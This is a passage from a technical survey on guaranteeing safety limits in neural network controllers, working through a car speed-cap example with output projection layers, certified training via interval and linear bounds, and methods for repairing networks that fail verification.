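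y_γ = z − A_γ⁺(A_γ z − b_γ) + (I − A_γ⁺A_γ)w.

The layer discards any point that breaks another limit and returns the remaining point nearest to z. A second network supplies w, which moves the point along the boundary.

The raw output (14, 8) has six combinations, and with w = 0 three of them give permitted points: (12, 6), (15, 3) and (15, −3). The layer returns (12, 6). If training has led to w = (2, −2) at this input, that point moves to (14, 4), so the car keeps its speed and steers less. HardNet always corrects the output this way, while CAffNet can learn whether to do so.

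Zhao and colleagues prove that the output obeys any number of linear limits, provided that a permitted output exists and the limits vary continuously with the input. They also prove a universal approximation theorem like HardNet's. The drawback is the number of combinations of limits, which can reach 2^m − 1 for m limits. One of their tests had five outputs, five inequalities and three equalities. Each equality counts as two inequalities, so there were 11 limits and 1,023 combinations. CAffNet took 1.3 seconds to solve 1,000 test problems, compared with about a millisecond for an ordinary network and 25.7 seconds for a conventional solver. A reduced version, which tries only single limits and the largest combinations, took about 45% less time and performed equally well.

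HardNet broke almost every equality in that test, but this doesn't contradict its theorem, because Zhao and colleagues deliberately chose more limits than HardNet accepts. Writing the limits differently can sometimes avoid the problem. In the CAffNet tests, HardNet produced small violations on a task with four limits, each covering a different part of the input range. On a similar task, Min and Azizan combined the four limits into one that changes with the input, and found no violations. The fixed and gap-dependent speed caps can be combined in the same way, into the single bound min(15, √(10d)).

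### Limits with curved boundaries

Linear limits cannot exactly describe some restrictions. For example, braking and cornering share the tyres' grip, so the permitted pairs of forward and sideways acceleration roughly fill a disc. A disc is convex, meaning that a straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. *Πnet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) projects outputs onto convex sets, which may depend on the input.

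Their layer describes the permitted set as the overlap of two sets that are easy to project onto, typically a plane for the equalities and a box for the bounds. Douglas–Rachford splitting alternates between the two projections and, under mild conditions, converges to the nearest point in the overlap. During training, the layer computes the gradient from the equation that the converged point satisfies instead of differentiating through every iteration.

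In practice, Πnet stops after finitely many iterations, so its output meets the equalities but may still violate an inequality by a small amount. Grontas and colleagues allow violations of up to 0.001 in a good solution, and Πnet stays well below that in their tests. A speed cap is an inequality, so Πnet gives a weaker guarantee on it than clipping does. An engineer could project onto a cap of 14.99, but a hard guarantee of 15 would still need a proven bound on the remaining error.

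Πnet is most useful for large problems. With 1,000 variables and 1,000 limits, it took 6.3 milliseconds per problem on a desktop graphics card, compared with 10.2 seconds for a conventional solver. But for a small convex problem with 100 variables, Πnet took 5.5 milliseconds, while a solver that reused earlier calculations took 0.6. Πnet would therefore offer little speed advantage for a car controller with two or three outputs.

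### Gradients at the boundary

Clipping can hinder training. Suppose the desired command for a sample is 14 and the raw output is 17. Clipping reduces the output to 15, so the car receives a command that is 1 too high. Lowering the raw output to 16.9 leaves the command at 15, so the slope of the error is zero and this sample has no effect on the weights.

Other samples usually keep training going, but every sample can have a zero gradient at once. If the example controller starts with (a, b, c) = (4, 4, 20), its raw output is at least 20 everywhere in the square. Every command is then 15, so every gradient is zero and training never changes the controller. It stays within the fixed cap but commands 15 m/s however small the gap is.

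Min and Azizan analyse when this happens with several outputs. The gradient at a sample vanishes if reducing the error would require moving the outputs only in directions that the broken limits block. They consider this rare in practice, because a batch usually contains other samples with useful gradients. In their demonstration, a two-output network trained on one data point got stuck at a learning rate of 0.01. Either adding a second data point or raising the learning rate to 0.1 freed it. A speed controller is more prone to this problem because it has only one output, so a broken cap blocks the only direction available. Min and Azizan also suggest a warm start, in which the network first trains without the layer, possibly with a penalty, so that most raw outputs comply before the layer is added.

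Schneider and Kuhn (2026), in *Soft-Radial Projection for Constrained End-to-End Learning*, change the layer itself so that the gradient doesn't vanish. They choose an anchor u₀ strictly inside the permitted convex set and compute

y = u₀ + r(‖z − u₀‖²)·(q(z) − u₀).

If z is in the permitted set, q(z) is z. Otherwise, q(z) is the point where the straight line from the anchor to z leaves the set. The factor r rises from a positive value towards 1 as z moves away from the anchor, but never reaches it.

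For speeds from 0 to 15, with u₀ = 7.5 and r(ρ) = 0.5 + 0.5·ρ/(ρ + 10), a raw output of 17 becomes 14.63 and one of 27.5 becomes 14.91, so changing the raw output still changes the command. Schneider and Kuhn prove that different raw outputs always give different permitted outputs, and that at almost every point the layer blocks no direction of change. They also prove a universal approximation theorem.

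The gradient can still be very small, only about 0.07 at a raw output of 17. The command also never reaches the boundary, and even a command of 14.99 requires a raw output of nearly 69. This is a drawback for a controller whose best command is often exactly the cap. The gap-dependent cap causes another difficulty, because at zero gap the only permitted speed is 0, so no anchor can lie strictly inside the range.

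The soft-radial layer's measured benefits depend on the task. Schneider and Kuhn trained a network to divide money among 11 assets with at most 25% in each. With the soft-radial layer, its Sharpe ratio, which compares average return with variability, was 0.70, compared with 0.60 for an earlier method that stops at the boundary along the same line and 0.44 for nearest-point projection. In a second task, sending taxis to 150 city zones, the soft-radial layer and three of the four other methods served 84% of demand, while nearest-point projection served 72%. The soft-radial layer took less than a millisecond in both tasks, and nearest-point projection took 6 to 11 milliseconds. Neither task involves steering a vehicle, so the results provide little evidence of how much a speed controller would gain.

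### Making the network linear on a chosen region

*POLICE* (Balestriero and LeCun, 2022) works inside the network rather than at its output. It forces a network of ReLUs or similar units to be affine (a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant) over one chosen convex region. The corner check used for Controller A then shows whether the speed cap holds throughout that region.

At every training step, the method computes each unit's input at all the corners of the region, layer by layer. If a unit is on at some corners and off at others, the method picks the state found at most corners and shifts the unit's bias just far enough to produce that state at every corner. Balestriero and LeCun prove that the network is affine on the region when each unit has the same state at all the corners. In their measurements, training steps took 1.4 to 6.6 times as long as usual. The finished network runs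 at normal speed because the shifts become part of its stored biases.

In Controller B, the input to h2 is x1 − x2. In the region where x1 and x2 both lie between 0.8 and 1, this is positive at only one of the four corners, so the vote switches h2 off. The unit becomes ReLU(x1 − x2 − 0.2), which is zero throughout the region. The controller is now affine there, with commands of 14, 15, 15 and 16 at the corners. It still breaks the cap at (1, 1), so training has to lower the command at that corner separately.

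The shift also changes commands outside the region. To reproduce the recorded 10.5 m/s at (0.5, 0), b must rise from 4 to about 6.67, which raises the command at (1, 0) from 15 to 16.3. Choosing the whole square as the region would prevent this, but it would also switch h2 off everywhere, and the controller could no longer fit the recorded drive because its hidden units are fixed.

The number of corners also limits the method. A triangle-like region in n dimensions has n + 1 corners, but a box has 2^n, which is over a million for 20 inputs. Balestriero and LeCun treat one region at a time and leave handling several at once to future work. For a plain speed cap, the clip is simpler and covers every input. POLICE makes more sense when the engineer wants linear behaviour in a particular region for its own sake.

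### During training or afterwards

An engineer can also train the network without the output layer that enforces the limit and add that layer later as a run-time filter. The guarantee is the same because the layer is still the last operation, but the quality of the driving can differ, even at inputs where the cap does not change the output.

Suppose the recorded drive has a fourth sample, 15 m/s at (1, 1). With the clip included during training, Controller B's weights (5, 4, 6) fit all four samples exactly, because the clip reduces the raw output of 16 to 15. Without the clip, no weights fit all four samples. The best fit gives 6.17, 10.67 and 15.17 m/s at the three samples on the diagonal, where the recorded values are 6, 11 and 15. Adding the clip after training corrects only the last of these.

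Min and Azizan compared the two approaches on a simulated wheeled robot that had to avoid two elliptical obstacles. They defined safety with a control barrier function h, which measures the safety margin and must stay at or above zero. h may not shrink faster than α·h. For example, with α = 0.5 per second and a margin of 10 m, the robot may approach an obstacle at no more than 5 m/s. For a suitable vehicle model, this is a linear limit on the command, so an output layer can enforce it.

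| Controller | Cost of the trajectory | Largest accumulated violation | Computing time in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Run-time filter on a simple controller | 948 | 0 | 579 ms |
| Ordinary network | 422 | 157.6 | 0.2 ms |
| Penalty training | 480 | 6.9 | 0.2 ms |
| HardNet | 519 | 0 | 2.7 ms |

HardNet's cost was 8% higher than penalty training's, a modest increase for removing the violations. The comparison with the filter is less fair, because the filter corrected a controller designed without considering obstacles, while HardNet's network was trained to reduce the cost of whole trajectories. Some of the difference between 948 and 519 may therefore come simply from using a trained network.

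Zhao and colleagues made a closer comparison by adding CAffNet's projection to a network that had been trained without limits. The robot got stuck near an obstacle and never reached its goal, whereas the robot trained with the projection arrived near the goal without a collision. They don't give a failure rate for the added projection, so the result shows only that the problem can occur. A plausible explanation is that the projection stops the robot at the obstacle, and the network, having trained without it, never learned what to do from there. Grontas and colleagues also keep their layer in place during training, because they say adding it later may give worse solutions.

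A filter still has practical advantages. It works with a network that somebody else trained, and it doesn't block gradients. Clipping and nearest-point projection work well as filters because they leave permitted commands unchanged. The soft-radial layer can change permitted commands. In the speed example, it would turn an acceptable 14 into 13.4, so Schneider and Kuhn intend it for training and not for correcting finished networks.

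### Where output layers stop working

All these layers work only if at least one command satisfies every rule. Suppose the car is doing 15 m/s under a rule that successive commands may differ by at most 0.5 m/s, and another car cuts in, leaving a gap of 10 m. The gap rule then requires at most 10 m/s and the smoothness rule at least 14.5 m/s. If the raw output is 12 m/s, HardNet's formula returns 12.5 m/s, which breaks both rules. The engineer has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority. Applying the gap cap last, for example, gives it priority over smoothness.

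Non-convex sets cause a different problem, because projecting onto them can make the output jump. A car approaching an obstacle may have to steer at least 5 degrees left or at least 5 degrees right. The nearest permitted angle then switches from one side to the other as the raw angle crosses zero. Zhao and colleagues faced a similar choice in their test, where a robot could pass each obstacle on any side. They replaced the permitted area with a smooth, slightly smaller one and derived a linear limit on the command from it. This restores the guarantee but excludes some safe positions.

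The layer also needs the limit as a formula whose constants are known. The gap-dependent cap assumes the car can brake at 5 m/s². On ice, the car might manage only 1 m/s², which lowers the safe speed at a gap of 10 m to about 4.5 m/s, but a layer that still assumes 5 m/s² would allow 10 m/s.

The layer cannot enforce most rules that compare outputs at different inputs, because it receives only one input at a time. For example, it cannot guarantee that a small change in a camera image causes only a small change in the command, or that a longer gap never lowers the speed. The smoothness rule for successive commands is an exception, since the controller can store its previous command and clip the next one to within 0.5 of it. If the network outputs a whole plan, the layer can instead limit the changes between the plan's steps. Grontas and colleagues did this for groups of vehicles, limiting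 speed, acceleration and jerk at every step. They left collision avoidance between the vehicles to future work, because it makes the permitted set non-convex.

The control barrier function turns a rule about the vehicle's later states into a limit on its current command. The guarantee holds only if the vehicle model is accurate and the vehicle starts with a margin of at least zero. The theory also requires the command to satisfy the limit at every instant, but the simulated robot in the HardNet experiment received a new command only every 0.02 seconds.

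## Training on bounds that cover every input

Rules that an output layer cannot enforce need another route to a guarantee. Certified training keeps the penalty from penalty training but computes it from a guaranteed bound over the whole input region instead of from sampled inputs:

L = L_task + λ·max(0, U − 15).

Here U is a proven upper bound on the command over the region with the current weights. If U is 15 or less, the penalty is zero and the cap holds at every input in the region, including unsampled ones.

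### Interval bounds

Interval bound propagation is the simplest way to compute U. It carries a lower and an upper limit for every number in the network, one layer at a time. Suppose the inputs z to a layer lie between l and u. Write W⁺ for the weight matrix with its negative entries set to zero, and W⁻ for the matrix with its positive entries set to zero. Then Wz + b lies between

W⁺l + W⁻u + b and W⁺u + W⁻l + b,

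because a positive weight gives its largest result at the largest input and a negative weight at the smallest. ReLU never falls as its input rises, so it turns the interval from l to u into the interval from max(0, l) to max(0, u).

In the running example, x1 and x2 lie between 0 and 1, so x1 + x2 lies between 0 and 2 and x1 − x2 between −1 and 1. After the ReLUs, h1 is at most 2 and h2 at most 1, which again gives Controller A a ceiling of 18. Controller B's ceiling is 20, but its true maximum is 16.

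The ceilings are too high because the method lets h1 and h2 vary independently, although h1 reaches 2 only at (1, 1), where h2 is 0, and h2 reaches 1 only at (1, 0), where h1 is 1. *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* calls this the dependency problem, in which interval methods treat each appearance of a variable in a calculation as a separate variable. The excess can grow in a deeper network because each layer starts from the previous layer's intervals.

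The way an engineer writes a formula can therefore determine whether a proof succeeds. The same paper gives an example in which a quantity must not exceed zero. For one expression of that quantity, interval arithmetic gives a range of −5.75 to 1.5, which is too loose to prove the limit holds. An equivalent expression with fewer repeated terms gives −5 to 0, which proves it.

### Linear bounds

The CROWN family of methods bounds each output by a linear function of the measurements instead of by a single number. For a ReLU whose input z lies between a negative l and a positive u, it uses two straight lines:

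α·z ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ u·(z − l)/(u − l), with α anywhere from 0 to 1.

The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. If z cannot change sign, the ReLU is linear and needs no approximation.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026) explain in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* how the calculation runs backwards from the output. To find an upper bound on the command, it starts from the command's exact formula and replaces each hidden unit with its upper line if the unit's weight is positive, or its lower line if the weight is negative. It then substitutes in the previous layer's formula and repeats until only the measurements remain. The signs of the coefficients in the final formula show at which corner of the input box that formula is largest.

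For Controller A, h1 equals x1 + x2 throughout the square, and h2 is at most (x1 − x2 + 1)/2. This gives

v ≤ 6 + 4(x1 + x2) + 2(x1 − x2 + 1) = 8 + 6x1 + 2x2,

which is at most 16. The ceiling is lower than 18 because the formula keeps track of x2, which raises h1 but lowers the line above h2. A ceiling of 16 still doesn't prove the cap. Bounding the left half of the square and the two right-hand quarters separately lowers it to exactly 15, which does.

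Li and colleagues say that one such pass takes about as long as an ordinary gradient calculation, so training can repeat it at many steps.

### Lowering the ceiling by training

For positive a and b, the interval ceiling in the example is

U = c + 2a + b.

Its slope is 2 with respect to a and 1 with respect to b and c, so gradient descent can lower it like any other loss. On Controller B, the penalty on the recorded samples was zero, but the certified penalty starts at λ × 5 without any search for bad inputs. Linear bounds also have slopes with respect to the weights, because they use the same kinds of operations as the network.

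The drawback is that training has to bring the ceiling within the limit, even though the ceiling may be far above any real command. Suppose we lower Controller B's ceiling to 15 by reducing only a.

| How the ceiling is computed | a | Highest real command (m/s) | Shortfall at (0.5, 0.5) (m/s) | Shortfall at (0.5, 0) (m/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interval bound | 2.5 | 12.5 | 2.5 | 1.25 |
| Linear bound | 3.5 | 13.5 | 1.5 | 0.75 |
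| Exact maximum | 4.5 | 15 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

With interval bounds, the weights become (2.5, 4, 6) and the vehicle never reaches the top 2.5 m/s of its allowed speed range. It also drives too slowly at two of the three recorded inputs, neither of which was near the cap.

Training all three weights does better. With λ = 2 and the sum of the three squared errors as the task loss, the training loss is lowest at weights of about (3.33, 1.22, 7.11). At those weights, the interval ceiling is exactly 15, and the highest command the controller can actually output is 13.8. The errors on the recorded samples are 1.1, 0.6 and 1.1 m/s.

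Training has reduced the weight b from 4 to 1.2. In both Controller B and the new controller, b equals the gap between the interval ceiling and the true maximum, so the bound is now tighter. This makes the network easier to verify, but the output now depends little on h2, the unit that made the controller respond differently on each side of the diagonal.

For a fixed speed cap, the clip loses none of this accuracy. Certified training makes more sense for rules that no output layer can enforce, such as that a longer gap must never lower the speed. Li and colleagues handle such rules by adding the network's derivatives to the calculation and bounding those too. In the example, the command's slope in x1 is a where h2 is off and a + b where it is on, so for Controller A the slope lies between 4 and 8. It is never negative, which proves the rule for the whole square. If the lower bound on the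 slope were negative, training could penalise it in the same way it penalises a ceiling above 15.

### What a finished run proves

With λ = 1 instead of 2, training in the example settles at the weights (3.5, 1.5, 7). The interval ceiling used in the training loss is then 15.5, which is too high to prove the cap, although the controller never commands more than 14. A linear bound on the same weights gives 14.75, which is low enough to prove it.

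The guarantee therefore comes from a verification step inside training that calculates output bounds for the final weights. If those bounds show that the cap holds over the whole region, the network has a hard guarantee. A long training run or a steadily falling loss does not by itself prove that the cap holds. If somebody later retrains the network or rounds its weights to fit a smaller chip, the calculation has to run again.

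Training is not guaranteed to find weights that satisfy the required inequalities. *Training with Hard Constraints* proves that all the inequalities hold when the loss is zero. It also proves that if a network already satisfies them with some margin, its loss reaches zero once the cells covering the domain are small enough. This second theorem assumes that the bounds are sound and become exact as the cells shrink. Neither theorem shows that gradient descent will find such a network. The training algorithm stops when the loss reaches zero or the computing budget runs out, and in the second case it returns "UNSAT". In verification, "UNSAT" usually means that no solution exists, but here it means only that training didn't find one within the budget.

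The strictness requirement matters in practice. The controller (4.5, 4, 6) commands exactly 15 at (1, 1), which the cap allows, but its linear ceiling in a small square of side s at that corner is 15 + 2s. This ceiling approaches 15 as the square shrinks but never reaches it. Controller A's ceiling in the same square is 14 + 2s, which meets the cap when s is 0.5 or less. Engineers who want a proof by this route therefore need to leave a small margin below the cap.

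### Systems with random disturbances

*Training with Hard Constraints* reports experiments on a harder property than a speed cap, namely that a randomly disturbed system reaches its goal without entering an unsafe region. The certificate is a network V that assigns a number to every state. V must never be negative, must be at most 1 on the starting states and at least β on the unsafe ones, and must fall on average everywhere else until the system reaches the goal. If these conditions hold, the system succeeds with probability at least 1 − 1/β. The experiments used β = 20, for a target probability of 95%.

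The loss sums the amounts by which the bounds violate each condition in each cell. The condition that V falls on average involves V's first and second derivatives, so the certificate uses smooth sigmoid units instead of ReLUs. The method guarantees that the four inequalities hold, but they imply only a probabilistic guarantee about the system.

For a given controller and a random process whose number of states can be varied, the cost rose steeply:

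| States | Training time | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14 seconds | 607 |
| 3 | 11 minutes | 7,319 |
| 4 | 71 minutes | 61,228 |
| 5 | 32 hours | 342,208 |

An earlier method, which trains on samples and checks the cells afterwards, used 92,911 cells and took 54 seconds with two states, and ran out of memory with three states. But training on the bounds isn't always faster. On an inverted pendulum, it used less than a fifth as many cells as the earlier method but took 423 seconds, compared with 129.

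The method can also train the controller and the certificate together, and it reached zero loss on all four systems tried. This took under five minutes for the pendulum and nearly 23 hours for a simplified model of NASA's XV-15 tilt-rotor aircraft, with three states and a controller of 64 hidden units. The aircraft's commands stay within their limits because the controller's last operations are sigmoid and tanh functions, as in the squashing layer of the previous section. Training on bounds then handles the property that no formula on the command could express. The same approach seems sensible for a car, with the cap built into the controller and the computationally heavy bounds used only for rules about what the car does next.

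For larger systems, the paper uses random samples. With 100,000 samples, computing a certificate took 2.8 seconds for the five-state process and 9.5 seconds for a ten-state version. In the five-state case, it is nearly certain that the conditions fail on at most 0.056% of states, weighted by how often the sampling picks them. Nobody knows where any such states are, and the probability of success is guaranteed only if the conditions hold in every state.

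### Making the check cheap by design

Computing bounds usually takes more computation as the network grows. *SMLE* (Francobaldi and Lombardi, 2024) avoids most of this growth by changing the architecture. It splits the network into a large embedding, which is everything up to the last hidden layer, and a linear output layer. Between the two it inserts a clip, which keeps each embedding value between a lower and an upper limit. Two small auxiliary models compute these limits from the measurements. The output layer receives only values within the limits, so checking the output bounds doesn't require analyzing the embedding.

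In the running example, the embedding is (h1, h2) and the output layer is (a, b, c). With constant upper limits of 2 on h1 and 1 on h2, clipping never changes the embedding, but the check has to allow for h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 together. Controller A's ceiling is therefore still 18.

Limits that vary with the measurements can do much better. Let the upper limit be x1 + x2 for h1 and 1 − x2 for h2. Since x1 is at most 1, h2 never exceeds 1 − x2, so the clip still changes no command. But the ceiling is now

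6 + 4(x1 + x2) + 4(1 − x2) = 10 + 4x1,

which is at most 14, the true maximum. These limits are easy to find for two hidden units. In a real network, training has to find them.

SMLE trains by the projected gradient method, applied to the weights instead of the inputs. After each ordinary gradient step, it searches for measurements and permitted embedding values that would break the rule, then makes the smallest change to the output layer that removes the violation. With the constant limits, it would find h1 = 2 and h2 = 1 for Controller A and move the weights from (4, 4, 6) to (3, 3.5, 5.5). This lowers the ceiling to 15, but it also lowers the highest real command from 14 to 12. The controller already met the cap before the correction, and no measurement could have caused the violation that was removed.

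After ordinary training ends, the corrections continue until the search finds no violation or reaches an iteration limit. The guarantee holds only if the search finds no violation. Francobaldi and Lombardi have not proved that the process converges, but it converged for every model in their study.

The experiments covered three kinds of task, none involving a vehicle. The first was a set of nine synthetic regression tasks, each with six randomly generated linear rules. In the worst cases, a network trained on data corrected to obey the rules broke them on more than half of the test examples, while SMLE never broke them. The second task was forecasting 25 time series, with a cap on the change between successive predicted values. This rule has the same form as the smoothness limit on a vehicle's planned speeds. SMLE's accuracy was close to that of the alternatives in most cases.

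The third task was labelling data under a rule that certain labels must never appear together. SMLE took about twice as long per prediction as an ordinary network. Correcting each prediction afterwards took up to about 8,000 times as long, because every correction required solving a hard combinatorial problem. SMLE's advantage in prediction time would disappear for a speed cap, where the correction is a single min operation.

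The choice of auxiliary model mattered less in these tests than in the running example. Constant limits explained 0.814 of the variance on synthetic regression and 0.958 on forecasting, compared with 0.819 and 0.953 for linear limits. Francobaldi and Lombardi leave floating-point errors to future work, so their guarantee applies to the network as exact arithmetic would compute it. If a ceiling lands exactly on the cap, a small rounding error could go unnoticed.

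### A quadrotor with ten states

*Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis* applies linear bounds to a simulated quadrotor whose ten states are position, velocity, thrust and three angles. The property is contraction, which means roughly that any two flights within the region converge exponentially. A contracting controller can follow a planned path because the gap between the actual flight and the plan keeps shrinking.

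Contraction depends on how the paper measures distance between states, so training adjusts two networks, one for the controller and one for the distance, each with two hidden layers of 32 units. At every step, bound propagation gives a range for each entry of a 10 × 10 matrix, and the region is contracting if every matrix within those ranges passes a test. Checking every combination of extreme entries would require testing 2¹⁰⁰ matrices, but a theorem from 1994 reduces this to 2¹⁰, or 1,024, which a graphics card can check in parallel.

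The training region started at 1% of its final size and was enlarged each time the loss reached zero. The final region covers positions up to 10 units from the centre in each direction, and roll and pitch angles of up to 22.5 degrees. Training took 644 seconds on a desktop computer.

This is far less than the 32 hours for five states in the previous experiments, but the two problems are very different. The quadrotor has no random disturbances, and its region had to be divided only along roll and pitch, into 100 cells. The comparison still suggests that the number of states matters less than how finely the region has to be divided.

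The quadrotor's certificate contains no output limit. The paper leaves two things to future work: bounding the commands and proving that the quadrotor stays inside the region. Some simulated flights left the region before returning. An engineer could clip the commands, but adding the clip after training would change the controller that the proof describes, so the clip would have to be part of the network when the bounds are computed.

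### Bounds in training or only afterwards

The other route to a proof is to train on counterexamples and compute bounds only at the end, with a verifier. Li and colleagues consider the resulting networks harder to verify and more dependent on a carefully chosen starting point. They report that, for a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, a model from certified training was 5 times faster to verify than one trained on counterexamples. The tutorial doesn't give the verification times or the number of training runs, so this figure is only weak evidence for the size of the effect. It is plausible that certified training speeds up verification, since training on the ceiling in the running example shrank the gap between the ceiling and the true maximum from 4 to 1.2.

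However, a proof doesn't require certified training. In *Learning Neural Network Controllers with Certified Robust Performance via Adversarial Training*, Junnarkar, Sonmez and Arcak (2026) trained controllers on the worst inputs that projected gradient descent could find. The guarantee came entirely from checking the finished controllers with α,β-CROWN. The certified regions were up to 78 times as large as those from a classical method based on matrix inequalities. That comparison shows the value of learned controllers and a modern verifier, but it doesn't test whether training with bounds would have enlarged the regions further.

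The two approaches can also be combined. Li and colleagues suggest adding a counterexample penalty to the certified loss. When the bounds are still loose, the certified loss penalizes overestimates, such as Controller A's ceiling of 18, as if they were real violations, but a counterexample is always a real violation.

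## Repairing a network that fails verification

A counterexample, such as (1, 1) for Controller B, does not show how to fix the network. Repair means changing the trained network until it meets the property, while trying to preserve the rest of its behaviour. An engineer can retrain the network on the counterexample, compute new weights by solving an optimisation problem, or add a small network that corrects the output near the fault.

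A fixed speed cap does not require repair, because clipping the output is simpler and covers every input. Repair is more useful for rules that an output layer cannot enforce, such as a limit on how strongly the command reacts to the gap. The cap is still a convenient example because the arithmetic is short.

### Retraining on counterexamples

The usual repair method is to run the verifier, add the counterexample to the training data with a corrected output, and retrain the network. These steps are repeated until the verifier proves the property.

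For Controller B, the engineer would add the input (1, 1) with a target of 15 m/s. Retraining to minimize the sum of squared errors then gives a command of 15.17 at that input, which still exceeds the limit because the network must also fit the three recorded samples. Adding copies of the new sample has the same effect as increasing the weight on a squared penalty. Ten copies lower the command to 15.02, but no number of copies lowers it to 15. Setting the target slightly below the limit does work. A single copy with a target of 14.8 gives a command of exactly 15.

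Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, analyse a stricter loop that turns each counterexample into a constraint. After N rounds, the repair step solves

minimise J(θ) subject to f(x_i) ≤ 15 for i = 1, …, N,

where θ stands for the weights, x_1 to x_N are the counterexamples so far, and J measures what the repair costs, for example the training loss or the distance from the old weights. With the squared error on the recorded drive as J, the counterexample (1, 1) leads to the same weights as the linear penalty there did, (4.4, 4.2, 6.2), and the loop ends after one repair.

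Boetius and colleagues prove that the repair loop always ends for linear regression models, linear classifiers and single ReLU neurons. They also prove that it can run forever for ReLU networks if the input region is unbounded, or if the verifier may return any counterexample instead of the worst one. The most important case for controllers is a ReLU network on a bounded region with a verifier that returns the worst violation, and it is not yet known whether the loop always ends there.

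With controller B, the loop may never end if the counterexamples are poorly chosen. Suppose the engineer changes only a, and the verifier returns (0.95, 0.95). Lowering a to 4.74 brings the command there down to 15, but the command at (1, 1) is still 15.47. The verifier could next return (0.975, 0.975), then (0.9875, 0.9875), moving halfway to the corner each time. Every one of these inputs violates the limit, so each leads to another repair. A verifier that returns the worst corner avoids this. As long as only a, b and c change, the worst violation occurs at one of the square's four corners, so the loop needs at most four repairs.

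In practice, the theoretical weakness seems to matter little. Boetius and colleagues repaired aircraft collision-avoidance networks and a digit classifier using two kinds of verifier, one that stops at the first counterexample and one that searches for the worst violation. Stopping at the first counterexample consistently led to faster repairs. Searching for the worst violation often took fewer rounds, but each search took longer. Falsifiers, programs that look for counterexamples but cannot prove that none exist, could save much more time. A repair loop that uses one still needs a verifier at the end, and an engineer still has to limit the number of rounds.

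### Retraining on the whole unsafe region

A single counterexample does not show how far the fault extends. In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2021) compute every input that produces an unsafe output. Their method passes the input region through the network layer by layer, splitting it wherever a ReLU switches between on and off. It then traces the unsafe outputs back to the inputs that cause them.

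For Controller B, this would produce the two thin triangles found earlier, whose corners are (1, 0), (0.9, 0.9), (0.8, 1) and (1, 1). The method adds these corners, which include the worst violation, to the training data and moves each unsafe output slightly past the nearest safe value. It also adds samples from the safe regions. It repeats the retraining until no unsafe region remains and performance is above a set threshold, so a finished repair is proven safe over the whole region.

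Yang and colleagues limit the number of pieces by first computing a quick bound for each one and discarding those that the bound proves safe. This makes the analysis about five times as fast and halves its memory use. They tested the method on collision-avoidance networks with 300 ReLUs and five inputs, and on a simulated rocket lander. They report repairing every unsafe network with negligible loss of performance.

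A proof that a repaired network meets a rule covers only the rule as written. These collision-avoidance networks give the advice with the highest score. For an intruder 1,500 to 1,800 feet away and almost straight ahead, the printed rules require only that "clear of conflict" not have the lowest score, so a network could meet them and still give that advice. The rules may come from an older version in which the lowest score determined the advice, but repairing a network to meet them as printed would not remove the danger.

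### Editing the last layer

Retraining changes weights step by step, but an engineer can also calculate them directly. The simplest case changes only Controller B's last layer, (a, b, c). The hidden units stay as they are, so checking the four corners of the square is still enough:

c ≤ 15, c + a ≤ 15, c + a + b ≤ 15, c + 2a ≤ 15.

These conditions are linear in the weights, so finding the smallest total change is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that computers solve quickly. Controller B breaks only the last condition, with 6 + 10 = 16. To fix this, c would have to fall by 1, but a only has to fall from 5 to 4.5 because it counts twice. The new controller has a hard guarantee over the whole square.

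The repair also changes commands that were already safe. It lowers the command by 0.5·(x1 + x2), so only the command at (0, 0) stays the same. At (0.5, 0.5), the command falls from 11 to 10.5 m/s. The average reduction over the square is 0.5 m/s, compared with 0.02 m/s for a clip, which changes commands only in the 6% of the square where they violate the limit.

No other edit of the last layer could avoid this. Along the diagonal, the command is a linear function of the inputs, so its value in the middle is the average of the values at the two ends. If the command at (0, 0) stays at 6 and the command at (1, 1) falls to 15, the command in the middle must be 10.5. No values of a, b and c can therefore meet the cap and also reproduce the recorded 6 and 11, but the clip can do both because it adds a bend to the function.

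### Provable repair and local patches

Editing an earlier layer gives more freedom, but the edit is harder to calculate because changing the layer's weights can switch units on or off, and the output is then no longer linear in those weights. Sotoudeh and Thakur's provable repair (2021) avoids this by splitting the network into two linked copies, one that keeps the old weights and determines which units are on, and another that uses the edited weights to compute the values. Since the edit can't change which units are on, the output at each listed input is linear in the weights of a single edited layer, and a linear program finds the smallest edit.

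To cover a region, the method lists every linear piece of the network inside it and imposes the limit at each piece's corners. Boetius and colleagues say this is limited to two-dimensional input spaces. The split also allows the output to jump suddenly. Suppose an edit changed h2's value to x1 − 0.9·x2 but left its switch at x1 = x2. Crossing the diagonal near (1, 1) would make h2 jump from 0 to 0.1, and Controller B's command would jump by 0.4 m/s. Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, consider the method unusable for robot control because of these jumps.

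Its successor, APRNN, keeps a single ordinary network. It adds constraints to the linear program so that every unit keeps its chosen on or off state at each listed input, which keeps the calculation linear and the output free of jumps. For a region, APRNN applies such constraints at every corner of the region, much as POLICE does, so the number of corners again limits the method.

REASSURE, by Fu and Li (2022), keeps the original weights and attaches a patch for each linear piece that contains a violation. A patch is a small network that corrects the output inside its piece and has little effect elsewhere. Controller B needs a patch on both triangles. One solution is to subtract the smaller of x1 and x2 from the command. This lowers the command at (1, 1) to 15 and leaves the recorded 10.5 at (0.5, 0) unchanged, but it also lowers the command at (0.5, 0.5) to 10.5.

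Fu and Li present the method as sound and complete. Tao and Thakur dispute this in *Provable Editing of Deep Neural Networks using Parametric Linear Relaxation*, citing the APRNN paper as showing that the method is neither. They also point out that it uses a lot of time and memory. Each patch covers only one linear piece, so a large region can need a great many patches.

### Bounds with the weights as unknowns

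Tao and Thakur's method, PREPARED, repairs a network over a whole region of inputs without listing the region's corners or linear pieces. It calculates interval bounds, as certified training does, but treats some of the network's weights as unknowns in a linear program.

If a measurement x lies between l and u, the largest value of w·x is the larger of w·l and w·u. Both are linear in the unknown weight w, so the program introduces an upper bound V and requires

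V ≥ w·l and V ≥ w·u.

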